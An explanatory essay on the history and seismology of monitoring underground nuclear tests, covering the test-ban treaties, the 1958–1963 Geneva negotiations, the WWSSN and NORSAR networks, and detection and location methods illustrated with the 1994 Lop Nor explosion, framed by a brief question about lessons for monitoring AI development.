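# Seismic monitoring of nuclear tests, and what AI monitoring could learn from it

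## Underground tests, seismic waves and the test-ban treaties

Seismic monitoring of nuclear tests means recording the ground motion from underground nuclear explosions and using the records to work out whether a test took place, where, and how large it was. The instruments are usually outside the country that runs the tests, which often has not agreed to be monitored. Governments monitor tests to follow a rival's weapons programme, which they would want to do even without a treaty, and to check that the rival keeps to the treaties it has signed. The practice grew out of the Cold War in the late 1950s and continues today.

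Which features kept the monitoring going when relations were hostile, and which of them could carry over to monitoring AI development?

### Why states test, and why they went underground

*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) quotes Donald Kerr, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, who called testing "a process intimately intertwined with the design of nuclear weapon systems". (The CTBT is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996.) Tests also show what a nuclear explosion does to military equipment, as the foreword to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* (1989) notes. The CTBTO (2026), the organisation in Vienna that prepares the treaty's verification, wants testing stopped but agrees that it is a key step in weapons development. It argues that a ban therefore holds back both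 newcomers and countries with established arsenals. If testing is this important to weapons development, a list of a rival's tests and their sizes is a rough record of its weapons programme.

The size of a nuclear explosion is given as its yield, the energy it releases, measured in kilotons (thousands of tonnes) of TNT. In 1954 the United States set off a 15,000-kiloton bomb, called Bravo, in the open air. Its fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill. The risk of fallout also delayed tests. Gerald Johnson, who ran the test programme for the Livermore laboratory, recalled waiting up to three weeks in 1956 for a wind that would keep the local fallout acceptable.

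Testing underground solved both problems. On 19 September 1957 the United States fired Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton test in Nevada and the first anywhere whose radioactive products all stayed underground. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing everywhere except underground. They left underground tests legal partly because it seemed that seismic monitoring could not verify a ban on them. Richards and Zavales count more than 1,500 underground tests by six states over the next three decades, about one a week.

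Satellites can detect the flash of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, and acoustic sensors can detect an explosion in the ocean. An underground test that leaks no radioactive material gives outsiders little evidence. The experts who met in Geneva in 1958 could name only one way to detect a deep underground test, which was to measure the waves it sends through the ground.

### What the explosion does to the rock

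The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), written for the US Congress, gives the fullest account of an underground nuclear explosion for readers without a physics degree. The device releases its energy in less than a microsecond and turns the rock around it to vapour, forming a bubble of gas at about a million degrees and several million atmospheres. A shock wave spreads outward and crushes the rock it passes through, while the expanding gas opens a cavity behind it. The shock weakens with distance until it can no longer break the rock and only squeezes it. The rock then springs back, oscillates a few times and settles where it was. These oscillations become the seismic waves. By then most of the energy has gone into crushing and melting rock, so the waves that reach a seismometer on another continent carry only a small part of it.

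The rock's rebound also helps to seal the test. *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* explains that the rebounding rock locks around the cavity like the stones of an arch, with a stress greater than the pressure of the gas inside, which closes any cracks that have started to form. Later the gas pressure drops and the roof may fall in. The void then moves upward as rubble fills it from above. If it reaches the surface, it leaves a saucer-shaped crater, typically within hours of the explosion, though the same source says this can take days or even months. Some voids stop short of the surface because rubble fills them or strong rock bridges them, so the absence of a crater does not rule out a test.

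### The waves and the seismogram

Seismic waves come in two families. Body waves travel through the interior of the Earth and surface waves travel along the top of it.

The P wave (for "primary") is the faster of the two body waves. Like sound, it travels by compression and expansion, shaking the rock back and forth along its path, and it can pass through both solids and liquids. The S wave ("secondary") shakes the rock at right angles to its path and travels only through solids. Surface waves also come in two types. Rayleigh waves roll somewhat like ripples on a lake, and Love waves shake the ground from side to side.

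The Office of Technology Assessment gives a speed of about 3 kilometres per second for surface waves with a period of 10 seconds (one full oscillation every 10 seconds). S waves are faster, and P waves are about twice as fast as S waves, so P waves travel at some 6 kilometres per second or more. A 10-second surface wave is about 30 kilometres long from crest to crest. (The office gives 60, which would fit a period of 20 seconds.) Small irregularities in the Earth's structure disturb such long waves much less than they disturb the short body waves, and this later made surface waves attractive for measuring yield.

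An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so in theory it produces almost nothing but P waves. An earthquake, in which blocks of crust slide past each other, produces mostly S waves. Real explosions also produce some S waves, because the cavity may be lopsided or the blast may release strain already in the rock.

A seismometer is basically a heavy mass on a spring, inside a frame fixed to the ground. When the ground moves, the frame moves with it, but inertia makes the mass lag behind. Electronics magnify the difference between their movements. By 1988, instruments could register a displacement of a hundred-millionth of a centimetre, about the spacing between atoms. Most observatories record movement in three directions at once (north-south, east-west and vertical) so that an analyst can reconstruct the full motion.

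A seismogram is a trace of ground motion against time. Wind, ocean waves and traffic shake the ground continually, and this background noise limits what a station can detect far more than the sensitivity of the instrument does. The P wave from a distant event appears first, then the S wave, then the surface waves. The gap between P and S widens with distance, so data from a single station are enough to estimate roughly how far away the source was. This order of arrival also helps detection, which depends mostly on the small P wave, because the surface waves have the largest amplitude and would hide the P wave if everything arrived together.

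### Magnitude

Seismologists express the size of an event as a magnitude, which is a base-10 logarithm, so each additional unit means ten times the amplitude. On Charles Richter's original scale, from the 1930s, the magnitude was the logarithm of the largest amplitude, in micrometres, that a standard instrument recorded 100 kilometres from an earthquake. An amplitude of 1,000 micrometres gave magnitude 3, and one of 10,000 gave magnitude 4.

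Test monitoring relies on two descendants of that scale, which work at any distance. The body-wave magnitude, mb, comes from the first few seconds of the P wave:

mb = log(A/T) + B(d, h)

Here A is the largest vertical movement of the ground, T is the period of the wave, and B is a correction for the distance d to the event and its depth h. The surface-wave magnitude, Ms, has a similar form:

Ms = log(A/T) + b log d + C

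Here b and C are numbers that seismologists have fitted to past observations, and several versions are in use. Both formulas need a distance correction because a wave weakens as it spreads and as the rock absorbs and scatters it. Analysts must therefore locate an event before they can calculate its magnitude. The corrections are averages and are never exactly right for a particular path, so seismologists publish an event's magnitude as an average over many stations.

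Treaties that limit the size of nuclear tests do so in kilotons, so seismologists have to convert magnitude to yield. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, an explosion of 1 kiloton in hard rock, with nothing done to muffle it, has an mb of about 4.0. The US National Academies' *Introduction* to the CTBT, a chapter from 1997, gives a range of 3.8 to 4.5 for the same yield, depending on the surroundings, and about 6.1 for the largest Soviet tests under a limit of 150 kilotons. Amplitude grows more slowly than yield. According to the same chapter, a 150-kiloton explosion produces waves about 50 times larger than a 1-kiloton explosion does, a difference of 1.7 magnitude units. The same magnitude can correspond to yields that differ by a factor of about ten, depending on whether the rock is wet and hard or dry and porous, or whether the region is old and stable or geologically active.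 The conversion was itself disputed in the 1970s and 1980s.

### Near and far

The distance between the event and the station matters as much as the size of the event. Seismologists call distances beyond about 2,000 kilometres teleseismic and shorter ones regional. Body waves recorded at teleseismic distances have travelled deep through the Earth, while waves recorded at regional distances have travelled through the crust or just beneath it.

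Regional waves are stronger and contain higher frequencies, which helps detect small explosions that a distant station might miss. They are also harder to interpret, because they reverberate in the crust, which differs from place to place. Among them, Pn and Sn are P and S waves that travel along the top of the mantle, the layer below the crust. Pg is a P wave that stays within the crust, and Lg is a shear wave that the crust traps and guides. Lg is usually the largest wave on a regional record. It can travel well beyond 2,000 kilometres across a continent, but it dies out quickly under an ocean, where the crust is thin.

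The distinction between regional and teleseismic distance mattered politically in the Soviet case. The country was so large that stations outside it were generally at teleseismic distance from its test sites. To record regional waves, the United States would have needed stations on Soviet soil, which required Soviet permission. It could study large explosions from abroad without that permission, but not the smallest ones.

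### The treaties

How small an explosion the monitors had to care about depended on what their governments had signed.

| Treaty | In force | What it bans | What monitors had to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Since 10 October 1963 | Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water; also underground ones whose debris crosses the border | Whether an explosion took place in a banned environment, or debris left the country |
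| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 (US and USSR) | Since 11 December 1990 | Underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons | The yield of the largest tests |
| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, 1976 (US and USSR) | Since 11 December 1990 | Other underground explosions above 150 kilotons each, or 1,500 kilotons for a group | The yield of every explosion, including each one within a group |
| CTBT, 1996 | Not in force | All nuclear explosions | Whether an event of any size was a nuclear explosion |

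The border rule is in Article I of the 1963 treaty (FCDO, 1964). The rule gave governments a reason to collect airborne debris even from tests that the treaty allowed.

The 1974 limit of 150 kilotons is about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017). Article II of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), left each side to check the other with its own "national technical means", meaning monitoring systems that need no help from the monitored state. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's systems. The treaty went unratified for sixteen years, but according to FAS, each government announced separately in 1976 that it would observe the limit. From then until ratification, the monitors were checking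 compliance with these pledges rather than with a treaty in force.

The 1976 treaty covered nuclear explosions for engineering projects, which both countries planned and the 1974 treaty did not cover. The Ford Presidential Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, a White House paper of the time, explains that a companion treaty was needed because a device for moving earth and a device for war use essentially the same technology. The 1976 treaty allowed a group of explosions to exceed 150 kilotons in total only if the other side could identify each one and determine its yield.

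Under the 1974 treaty, the argument was about the exact size of explosions. Those near the 150-kiloton limit send detectable signals over the whole surface of the Earth, so they were fairly easy to find and recognise. Under the CTBT's total ban, exact size hardly matters, and the difficulty is to find a very small explosion and distinguish it from the many earthquakes and mine blasts that look like it. No network can do this all the way down to zero yield. The National Academies chapter points out that a state can carry out nuclear explosions with a yield of less than a few pounds of TNT, which standard monitoring would miss. Whether the ban is "verifiable" therefore depends partly on how large an undetected test a government will tolerate, which seismologists cannot settle.

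The treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996 and is still not in force. Tonga signed and ratified it on 7 July 2026, bringing the totals to 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026). The treaty will enter into force only when all 44 states with nuclear technology named in an annex have ratified it. Nine have not: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed it either. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* ("What is the CTBT") reports that it did so to put itself on the same footing as the United States. The same nine had still not ratified the treaty at the end of August 2026, when the UN General Assembly discussed it after American and Russian threats to resume testing,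 according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*.

The main practical consequence of the treaty not being in force is that no state can demand an on-site inspection, which is a search of the ground where a suspicious event occurred. The monitoring stations are already operating, and the CTBTO sends their data to the states that have signed the treaty. In July 2026 it had 307 certified facilities in operation out of a planned 337.

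## Building a network outside the other side's territory

Between 1958 and 1963 the United States and Britain tried and failed to negotiate a network of monitoring stations on Soviet soil. In the same years the United States began setting up stations across much of the rest of the world, where it didn't need Soviet permission.

### Only one explosion to study

When governments asked early in 1958 whether seismologists could police a test ban, Rainier was the only underground nuclear explosion with records to study. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, announced that instruments had detected it no more than 250 miles (400 km) away. Scientists who knew this was wrong protested, and the commission raised the distance to 3,700 km because of a record from Alaska. That record proved little, because the same day's trace contains many other signals about as large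 as Rainier's, as Richards and Zavales point out. About ten earthquakes a day worldwide send out waves of that size. A small signal at one station therefore means little until analysts have matched it with signals from the same event at other stations.

A US government panel under the physicist Hans Bethe was more hopeful. It reported in April 1958 that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, backed by mobile inspection teams, could detect explosions as small as one or two kilotons. President Eisenhower then proposed that experts from both sides meet to work out how to monitor a test ban. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, first replied that a ban was a political matter, not a scientific one, but he agreed in May. The Soviet government saw the meeting as a formality on the way to a treaty, while the US government wanted to find out whether a treaty was possible.

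### The Geneva plan

The experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 "control posts", spaced to pick up the sound of explosions in the atmosphere, and wanted to leave underground tests to the existing earthquake observatories. The Western delegations did not trust observatories staffed by the country under suspicion. The only way the experts then accepted of telling an explosion from an earthquake was the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion pushes outward, so it should first move the ground upward at every station, while an earthquake should first move it downward at some. Switching a few wires at a station could make an upward movement register as a downward one.

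The American physicists Richard Latter and Harold Brown calculated that identifying 90% of events down to 1 kiloton would take about 650 stations. The Soviet delegation rejected this. William Penney, who led the British delegation, then suggested a network of 160 to 170 land posts, each with about ten seismographs, and ten ships. He expected this network to identify 90% of events down to 5 kilotons, and both sides agreed to recommend it.

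Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the other 10%. The Soviet experts expected about 20 such events a year and the Americans about 100. The West wanted every unexplained event to lead to an inspection automatically, while the Soviet Union wanted an international commission, on which every member had a veto, to decide each case. The experts left the question to the diplomats, who never settled it.

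### The same records, read two ways

In October 1958 the United States conducted several more underground tests in Nevada, in a series called Hardtack II. In January 1959 its negotiators told the Soviet side that seismic records from these tests contradicted the Geneva estimates. They said the proposed network would reliably identify explosions only down to about 20 kilotons, and that there were perhaps ten to fifteen times as many earthquakes equivalent in size to a given explosion as the Geneva experts had assumed.

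Seismologists from both sides met again at the end of 1959 to go through the data. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, used the verbatim records to reconstruct what happened. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko left out stations between 1,100 and 2,500 km from the explosions, because the Earth's structure weakens the waves at those distances and he thought the magnitudes unreliable. Carl Romney, who worked for the US Air Force, kept them in. The two sides also recalculated some magnitudes differently, and they ended up with different lines through the data:

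American: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + (2/3) log Y

M is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons. For 1 kiloton, log Y is zero, so the explosion has magnitude 3.65 on the American line and 4.2 on the Soviet one. This difference of about half a unit matters because small earthquakes are far more common than slightly larger ones. The Americans expected 25,000 earthquakes a year larger than a 1-kiloton explosion. The Soviet delegation expected 7,400 and had lowered its estimate to 3,000 by its final report.

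Neither side's estimate was right. A 1981 fit for Nevada, which Richards and Zavales quote, puts 1 kiloton at magnitude 3.92, almost exactly halfway between the two estimates, though the magnitude scales of 1959 do not match later ones exactly. At the main Soviet test site, 1 kiloton turned out to give about 4.45, so even the Soviet estimate was too low there.

Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality. No American criticised the American seismograph, and no Soviet scientist defended it. Bethe, who wanted a test ban, and Albert Latter, who opposed one, both argued that a tester could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Barth did not find that the American scientists had been told to disagree, or that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments. So few explosions were on record that honest experts could interpret the data in ways that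 agreed with their own governments.

### Twenty inspections, or three

In February 1960 the United States offered to ban underground tests only above magnitude 4.75, which its experts equated with about 20 kilotons. It wanted roughly twenty inspections a year in the Soviet Union. Moscow accepted the magnitude limit on the condition that both sides also paused smaller tests. It did not say how many inspections it would allow, but later offered three. It regarded inspectors as potential spies, and in 1962 it argued that each side's own monitoring was enough.

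Meanwhile the seismology improved. American estimates of shallow Soviet earthquakes had relied on records from 1932 and 1936. Better data cut the estimate for those above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40, of which only 10 to 15 would be hard to identify. By the end of 1962 the United States wanted eight to ten inspections, and Khrushchev offered two or three. He was also willing to accept "black boxes", sealed automatic seismographs that a group of American and Soviet scientists had suggested. The United States thought seven of these on Soviet soil might be enough. The Soviet Union would accept three, and the talks ended on 31 January 1963.

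According to American figures, eight to ten inspections a year would have covered most of the doubtful events, and two or three would have covered about a fifth. Kennedy also needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a comprehensive ban, and Richards and Zavales doubt that he had the votes even with a number of inspections Moscow could accept. The partial treaty of 1963 contained no provisions for verification, so each side would monitor the other from outside its territory.

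### The secret systems

The United States had begun monitoring from outside Soviet territory long before Geneva. Lizon's review of *Silencing the Bomb*, by the seismologist Lynn Sykes, dates the start to 1947, with a classified programme called "Long-Range Detection". The US Atomic Energy Detection System, which the Air Force runs, grew out of this work. The public learned of its results when officials chose to announce them. On 2 February 1962, for example, the Atomic Energy Commission announced a Soviet underground test in East Kazakhstan on the day it happened. The estimated yield was 40 to 50 kilotons. Outsiders could not inspect any classified records behind the announcement.

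The Soviet Union was even more secretive with its records. Nepeina and An (2021), in *Historical Seismic Stations in USSR and Registration Underground Nuclear Explosions*, report that more than 30 Soviet stations recorded the American tests on Amchitka, an island off Alaska. The national seismic service deliberately left the readings out of its catalogues. They survive because Kh. D. Rubinstein, of the Institute of Physics of the Earth in Moscow, compiled a list of the explosions that her colleagues had removed. Reports from some of the stations began to appear in the service's bulletins only around 1985.

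Keeping a monitoring network secret helps the government that runs it, because a tester who does not know where the stations are, or how good they are, cannot work out how large a test would go unnoticed. But the government then cannot show anyone else its evidence without revealing something about the network.

### Vela Uniform

After the bad news of early 1959, Eisenhower's science adviser appointed a panel under Lloyd Berkner to see how far seismology could improve. In March, the panel recommended 100 seismometers at each control post instead of ten, and unmanned stations every 170 km in earthquake zones, which it thought could identify 98% of 1-kiloton events. Those measures depended on a treaty. The panel also recommended modern instruments for 100 to 200 existing observatories around the world and a great deal of money for basic seismology. The government took this advice, which didn't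 require a treaty.

The panel suggested about $18 million a year for this work, plus $12 million a year for two years for test explosions. Until then the US government had spent about $0.7 million a year on pure seismology. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, now DARPA) took charge of the new programme and called it Vela Uniform. According to Barth, government funding for seismology rose more than thirtyfold. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, puts the programme's spending by 1970 at about $450 million, whereas the National Academies give $202 million for seismology over the same period. The larger figure probably includes other kinds of research.

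ARPA planned to record chemical and nuclear explosions whose location, time and yield were already known, so that seismologists could check their estimates against the true values. The Soviet Union complained that the United States could use the nuclear explosions to develop weapons. The complaint had some basis, since the Pentagon planned to attach weapons-effects experiments to them. ARPA went ahead with the chemical explosions and postponed the nuclear ones.

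Project Gnome, a 3-kiloton nuclear explosion in a New Mexico salt bed in December 1961, showed how much the seismologists had to learn. They expected salt to weaken the signal. Instead Gnome produced larger waves than a 5-kiloton test in Nevada had, and stations in Japan and Sweden recorded it. But the estimated depth was about 130 km, when the true depth was about 350 metres, because waves travel through the crust at different speeds in different regions. Under the inspection rules that Moscow had proposed, Gnome would have counted as an earthquake. (Vela's later Salmon and Sterling explosions, also in salt, tested how well a cavity muffles the waves.)

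Vela money also went to universities, where seismologists were free to publish. Much of the early work on using surface waves to identify explosions came from Columbia University's Lamont observatory, where Richards later worked. His paper with Zavales sharply criticizes the Pentagon's early estimates, and it acknowledges three decades of research support from ARPA, the Air Force and other government agencies.

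### An open network

Vela's best-known product was the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network (WWSSN), which the US Coast and Geodetic Survey built. Before it, observatories used instruments with different frequency ranges, so a strong signal at one station and a weak one at another might only mean that the seismographs differed. The WWSSN gave every station the same equipment. According to *The Albuquerque Seismological Lab WWSSN film chip preservation project*, each had three short-period sensors and three long-period ones, along with a clock, recorders and calibration equipment. The short-period sensors suited P waves and the long-period sensors suited surface waves. Operators calibrated the instruments by feeding in a known electric current and measuring how far the trace moved, to find how much each instrument magnified the ground's motion, according to the US Geological Survey's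 guide for data users (USGS, 2014).

The first station opened in Albuquerque in October 1961. There were 89 by the end of 1963 and eventually about 120. Local institutions ran them. The Charles Darwin Foundation, which looked after one in the Galápagos, sent its records to the Coast and Geodetic Survey every month and got money, logistical help and microfilm copies in return. The survey sold film copies of records from the whole network to anyone. The Albuquerque laboratory counts about 3.7 million films from 1962 to 1978, each covering one day. Ringler, Holland and colleagues (2025) have put scans online in *World-Wide Standardized Seismographic Network Film Chip Scans*.

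Observatories had good reason to accept, since they received modern instruments as a gift and their staff could use them to study earthquakes. *Seismograph Diplomacy*, a 2020 conference abstract, gives another reason, which is that the United States presented the network as basic science and did not tell the hosts its full surveillance purpose. Hosts that looked into it could probably have learned of the connection to test detection, because ARPA's *Project VELA Proceedings of Symposium, October 1960* described the planned network alongside the explosions for testing detection equipment.

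The Eastern Bloc, China, France and French-speaking African countries also received invitations but declined. Every issue of the network's newsletter included a map of its stations, and the blank area over the Soviet Union made the country look unwilling to help science.

The network also brought large gains in earthquake science. With identical instruments on every side of an earthquake, seismologists could compare the first movement at many stations and work out which way the rock had slipped. In 1967 Sykes used this method on earthquakes along the mid-ocean ridges and found the movement that the new theory of drifting plates predicted. The method worked well for large earthquakes, but it had disappointed the test-ban negotiators because noise often hides the first movement in small events.

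### The large arrays

Ringdal and colleagues argue that a network of single stations could not detect and identify underground tests satisfactorily. This led to interest in arrays, which are groups of seismometers whose records are combined to make weak signals easier to distinguish from noise. In 1965 ARPA built an array in Montana with 525 sensors spread over 200 km, and hoped that a few like it could monitor the whole world. Britain had its own programme, with medium-sized arrays at home and in Canada, India and Australia. Its weapons establishment still monitors foreign tests from a centre at Blacknest, according to Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett in *Earthquakes and nuclear war*.

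ARPA wanted its next large array in Norway, where the rock carries signals from the Soviet Union well. The foreign minister explained the plan to a parliamentary committee in June 1967, a day after the newspaper *Aftenposten* had printed the details. A Nordic committee had already estimated that an array the size of the one in Montana could detect events up to 1.5 magnitude units smaller than a single seismometer could, with waves about thirty times weaker. Parliament approved the agreement a year later, unanimously and without debate, with votes even from the Socialist People's Party, which was usually wary of working with the United States.

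The Norwegian array took two years to build and covered an area 110 km across, with 132 short-period seismometers in 22 groups. The builders needed agreements with 750 landowners. The United States paid 41 million kroner for the work in Norway, not counting the equipment it supplied. Norway's defence research establishment managed construction, but Norway's agreement with the United States allowed open sharing of the data, and the establishment put the data centre outside its own fence to show that the data were open. In July 1970 the new NORSAR institute, under a civilian research council, took over.

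The array was on foreign soil and funded by the United States, so it depended on both governments. Either could end the agreement with a year's notice, and in 1976 ARPA cut the array's size because it had decided to fund single stations instead.

### Had monitoring caught up by the late 1960s?

Richards and Zavales claim that by the late 1960s seismologists could do what the United States had wanted in 1963. Their main evidence is a 1983 study in which Sykes and two colleagues examined events of magnitude 4.5 and above. Location alone ruled out an explosion in 90% of cases, because the event was more than 30 km deep or more than 25 km out at sea. Comparing surface waves with body waves identified the remaining 10%. This was good enough if the United States needed to police a limit of magnitude 4.75.

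But the United States had dropped that limit in 1962 and was asking for a ban on all tests. Richards and Zavales give the desired capability as about magnitude 4, and concede that the WWSSN would have needed more help in Eurasia, where the Soviet Union was. The best evidence that surface waves could identify explosions below magnitude 4 dates from 1971 and covers only Nevada.

Later conversions from magnitude to yield make the claim look better. Magnitude 4.5 corresponds to about 5 kilotons in Nevada and little more than 1 kiloton at the main Soviet test site. The claim is therefore roughly right for ordinary tests of a few kilotons, though not for very small or muffled ones. An American official in 1969 did not have the Soviet figure, which seismologists published in 1992, so it was reasonable to doubt the claim at the time.

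### Who could check a government's claim?

In 1959 Romney told a Senate committee that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was about zero. Romney had overestimated the number of earthquakes and underestimated both the strength of the network and the signal from each kiloton, and each error made a test ban look harder to police. Few people could have corrected him, because only a few tens of institutions in the world did seismology and their paper records rarely left the building.

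The WWSSN let university seismologists buy its films, measure the waves and publish conclusions that differed from official ones, without security clearance or a government's permission. The films covered American tests as well as Soviet ones. The US government still had its classified records, but it was no longer the only source of evidence about what seismology could do.

Better evidence did not change policy quickly. In an interview in Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *Ear to the Ground, Listening for Nuclear Blasts*, Sykes recalls that Congress began to take notice of his papers only in the 1980s, when the Democrats controlled both houses. Open records are also useful only if somebody studies them. The first Soviet underground nuclear test took place on 11 October 1961, almost four months before the one Washington announced. Six stations of the new American network and one in Sweden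 recorded the October test. A 1962 Swedish report apparently identified it as a nuclear explosion, yet most lists of Soviet tests left it out until the 1980s.

The open arrangement also allowed Soviet scientists to take part. The Soviet Union stayed out of the WWSSN, but its scientists were among the guests who worked at NORSAR, on an array that the United States had paid for to record Soviet tests.

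## Detecting and locating an event

A monitoring station records ground motion continuously, and nearly all of it is noise. Detecting and locating a distant event means finding the few seconds of signal that came from it, matching them with signals at other stations and working out where the waves started. Computers now do most of this, and analysts check the results.

### Picking a signal out of the noise

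The background noise that limits what a station can detect changes with the hour and the season. China set off two nuclear explosions of almost the same size at its Lop Nor test site on 10 June and 7 October 1994. P waves from both reached NORESS, an array in southern Norway, with similar amplitudes, but they were 538 times as strong as the noise in June and 1,231 times as strong in October. According to NORSAR's *The Lop Nor nuclear explosions of 10 June and 7 October 1994* (1994), the June explosion came during Norwegian working hours, in a season when melting snow adds to the noise, while the October one came at about half past four in the morning. At ARCESS, in the far north of Norway, the noise was lower in June than in October.

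NORSAR estimated from the October ratio that NORESS would have detected a Lop Nor explosion about 2.5 magnitude units smaller. With June's noise, the same reasoning gives about 2.1 units.

Filtering removes some of the noise. Ocean waves shake the ground mostly with periods of several seconds, while the P wave from a distant explosion is strongest at around one oscillation per second. A filter can therefore remove the slow motion and leave most of the signal. For the June explosion, the NORSAR array's system kept frequencies between 1.2 and 3.2 oscillations per second. Nobody knows in advance which band will suit the next event, so detectors usually run on several bands at once.

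The standard detector then compares two running averages of the size of the ground motion:

STA/LTA = (average over about the last second) / (average over about the last minute)

The STA/LTA ratio is the short-term average of the recording's amplitude divided by its long-term average. In steady noise the ratio stays near 1. When a signal arrives, the short-term average jumps while the long-term one hardly moves, and the detector reports an arrival once the ratio passes a threshold, often around 3.5. The method can be used without knowing in advance what the signal looks like, which makes it robust, but a passing lorry can also trigger it.

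### Why an array helps

The front of a P wave reaches each sensor in an array at a slightly different time. A computer can shift the records to cancel these delays and then average them, which seismologists call forming a beam. With M sensors the result is:

beam = signal + (1/M) × (sum of the M noise records)

The signal is the same in every record, so averaging leaves it unchanged. The noise differs between sensors and partly cancels, so averaging M sensors reduces it by a factor of the square root of M. With 16 sensors, the signal-to-noise ratio is four times that of a single sensor. The base-10 logarithm of 4 is 0.6, so the array can detect events about 0.6 magnitude units smaller than a single sensor can. Doubling the ratio would take 64 sensors. By this rule, the 525 sensors in Montana would lower the detection threshold by about 1.4 units, slightly less than the 1.5 that the Nordic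 committee had hoped for.

Rost and Thomas (2002) explain in *Array Seismology* that the rule assumes the signal is identical at every sensor and the noise at each sensor is unrelated to the noise at the others. Neither assumption is quite true. The peak amplitude of the June 1994 explosion differed more than twofold between groups of sensors within the NORSAR array. In *Optimum beam deployment for NORESS P-wave detection*, Kvaerna and Mykkeltveit (1986) therefore calculated the real gain at NORESS from both the signal lost in averaging and the noise removed.

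The best spacing between sensors depends on the wave, because sensors close together share the same noise and sensors far apart record different signals. *Prediction of the Kamchatka July 29, 2025, earthquake* (Kitov, 2026) gives a width of 1 to 5 km for arrays that record regional P waves and 15 km or more for arrays that record teleseismic ones.

The delays also show where the wave came from. The computer tries many combinations of direction and speed and keeps the one that produces the strongest beam. The speed here is the apparent velocity, which is how fast the wave front sweeps across the surface:

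apparent velocity = (wave speed in the rock below) / sin i

The angle i is measured from the vertical. Waves from distant events come up steeply, so they sweep across the array faster than they travel through the rock. If the rock carries P waves at 6 km per second, an apparent velocity of 14.7 km per second means the wave arrived 24 degrees from the vertical. Apparent velocity increases with distance in a known way, so one array can estimate both the direction and the distance of an event.

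### Grouping arrivals into one event

Each station produces a long list of detections, most of them unrelated to each other. To sort them, a program tries possible sources all over the Earth. For each source, it predicts when the waves would reach every station, from what direction and at what speed, and looks for detections that match.

Some groups fit by chance, so the International Data Centre (IDC) in Vienna scores each group. A P wave at an array adds 1.0 for its arrival time and 0.4 each for its direction and apparent velocity, for a total of 1.8. An arrival time at a single station adds 1.0. Two arrays and a single station therefore score 4.6, the minimum for the list that analysts have reviewed. The minimum for the automatic lists is 3.55, so two arrays, which score 3.6, are enough.

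Grouping can go wrong even when the signal is very clear. The automatic system at the NORSAR array measured the first arrival from the October 1994 explosion precisely, but then used a later detection, from the tail of the same signal, to define the event, so the location was wrong. *Lop Nor Revisited* (Waldhauser, Schaff and colleagues, 2004) reports that some arrivals labelled as P waves in Chinese bulletins were apparently reflections from the Earth's core.

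### From arrival times to a position

An event has four unknowns: latitude, longitude, depth and origin time, which is the moment the waves started. The program begins with a guess and uses a table of travel times to predict each arrival. It then adjusts the guess to make this sum as small as possible:

sum over stations of [(observed arrival − predicted arrival) / expected error]²

It repeats the adjustment until the estimate stops changing. The sum can also include directions and apparent velocities, which helps when few stations recorded the event.

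Depth is the hardest of the four to determine. A deeper source has a slightly shorter path to distant stations, so its waves arrive a little sooner, but an earlier origin time has the same effect. A better clue comes from the wave that travels up from the source, reflects off the surface and follows the P wave to the station. The gap between the two arrivals grows with depth. For an explosion a few hundred metres down, the gap is so short that the two waves overlap, so programs often assume a depth. For the June 1994 explosion, the NORSAR array's automatic system used 33 km, a conventional default.

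Location errors come from misreading the start of a weak signal and from using travel-time tables that ignore differences between regions, which is how Project Gnome's depth was calculated as 130 km. They also depend on where the stations are. Adding stations averages out reading errors, but it doesn't remove an error in the tables that affects every station the same way.

### The Lop Nor test of 10 June 1994

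NORSAR published the automatic readings from six arrays in northern and central Europe. Each error below is the difference between a reading and the value predicted from the US Geological Survey's location.

| Array | P wave arrived (GMT) | Timing error | Direction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apatity, north-west Russia | 06:33:31.0 | +0.4 s | −16.9° |
| FINESS, Finland | 06:33:50.5 | +0.6 s | +1.8° |
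| ARCESS, northern Norway | 06:33:56.4 | +0.1 s | −6.0° |
| NORESS, southern Norway | 06:34:46.7 | +0.6 s | +4.2° |
| NORSAR, southern Norway | 06:34:47.0 | +0.6 s | +0.9° |
| GERESS, Germany | 06:35:06.4 | −0.3 s | −1.7° |

The wave reached Apatity 95.4 seconds before GERESS. It crossed the surface at about 14 km per second, so the source was roughly 1,300 km closer to Apatity than to GERESS. This difference in distance puts the source somewhere on a curve across the map. Other pairs of arrays give other curves, and the source lies near where they cross.

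The times were much more useful than the directions. A timing error of 0.6 seconds corresponds to about 8 km on the ground, whereas following Apatity's direction would have missed Lop Nor by more than 1,000 km.

Ten years later, Waldhauser and colleagues established where the explosion had been to within about a kilometre, which makes it possible to check the locations from 1994. (The Intelligent Monitoring System in the table was a computer system that combined readings from several arrays. It is not the treaty's International Monitoring System, which has the same initials.)

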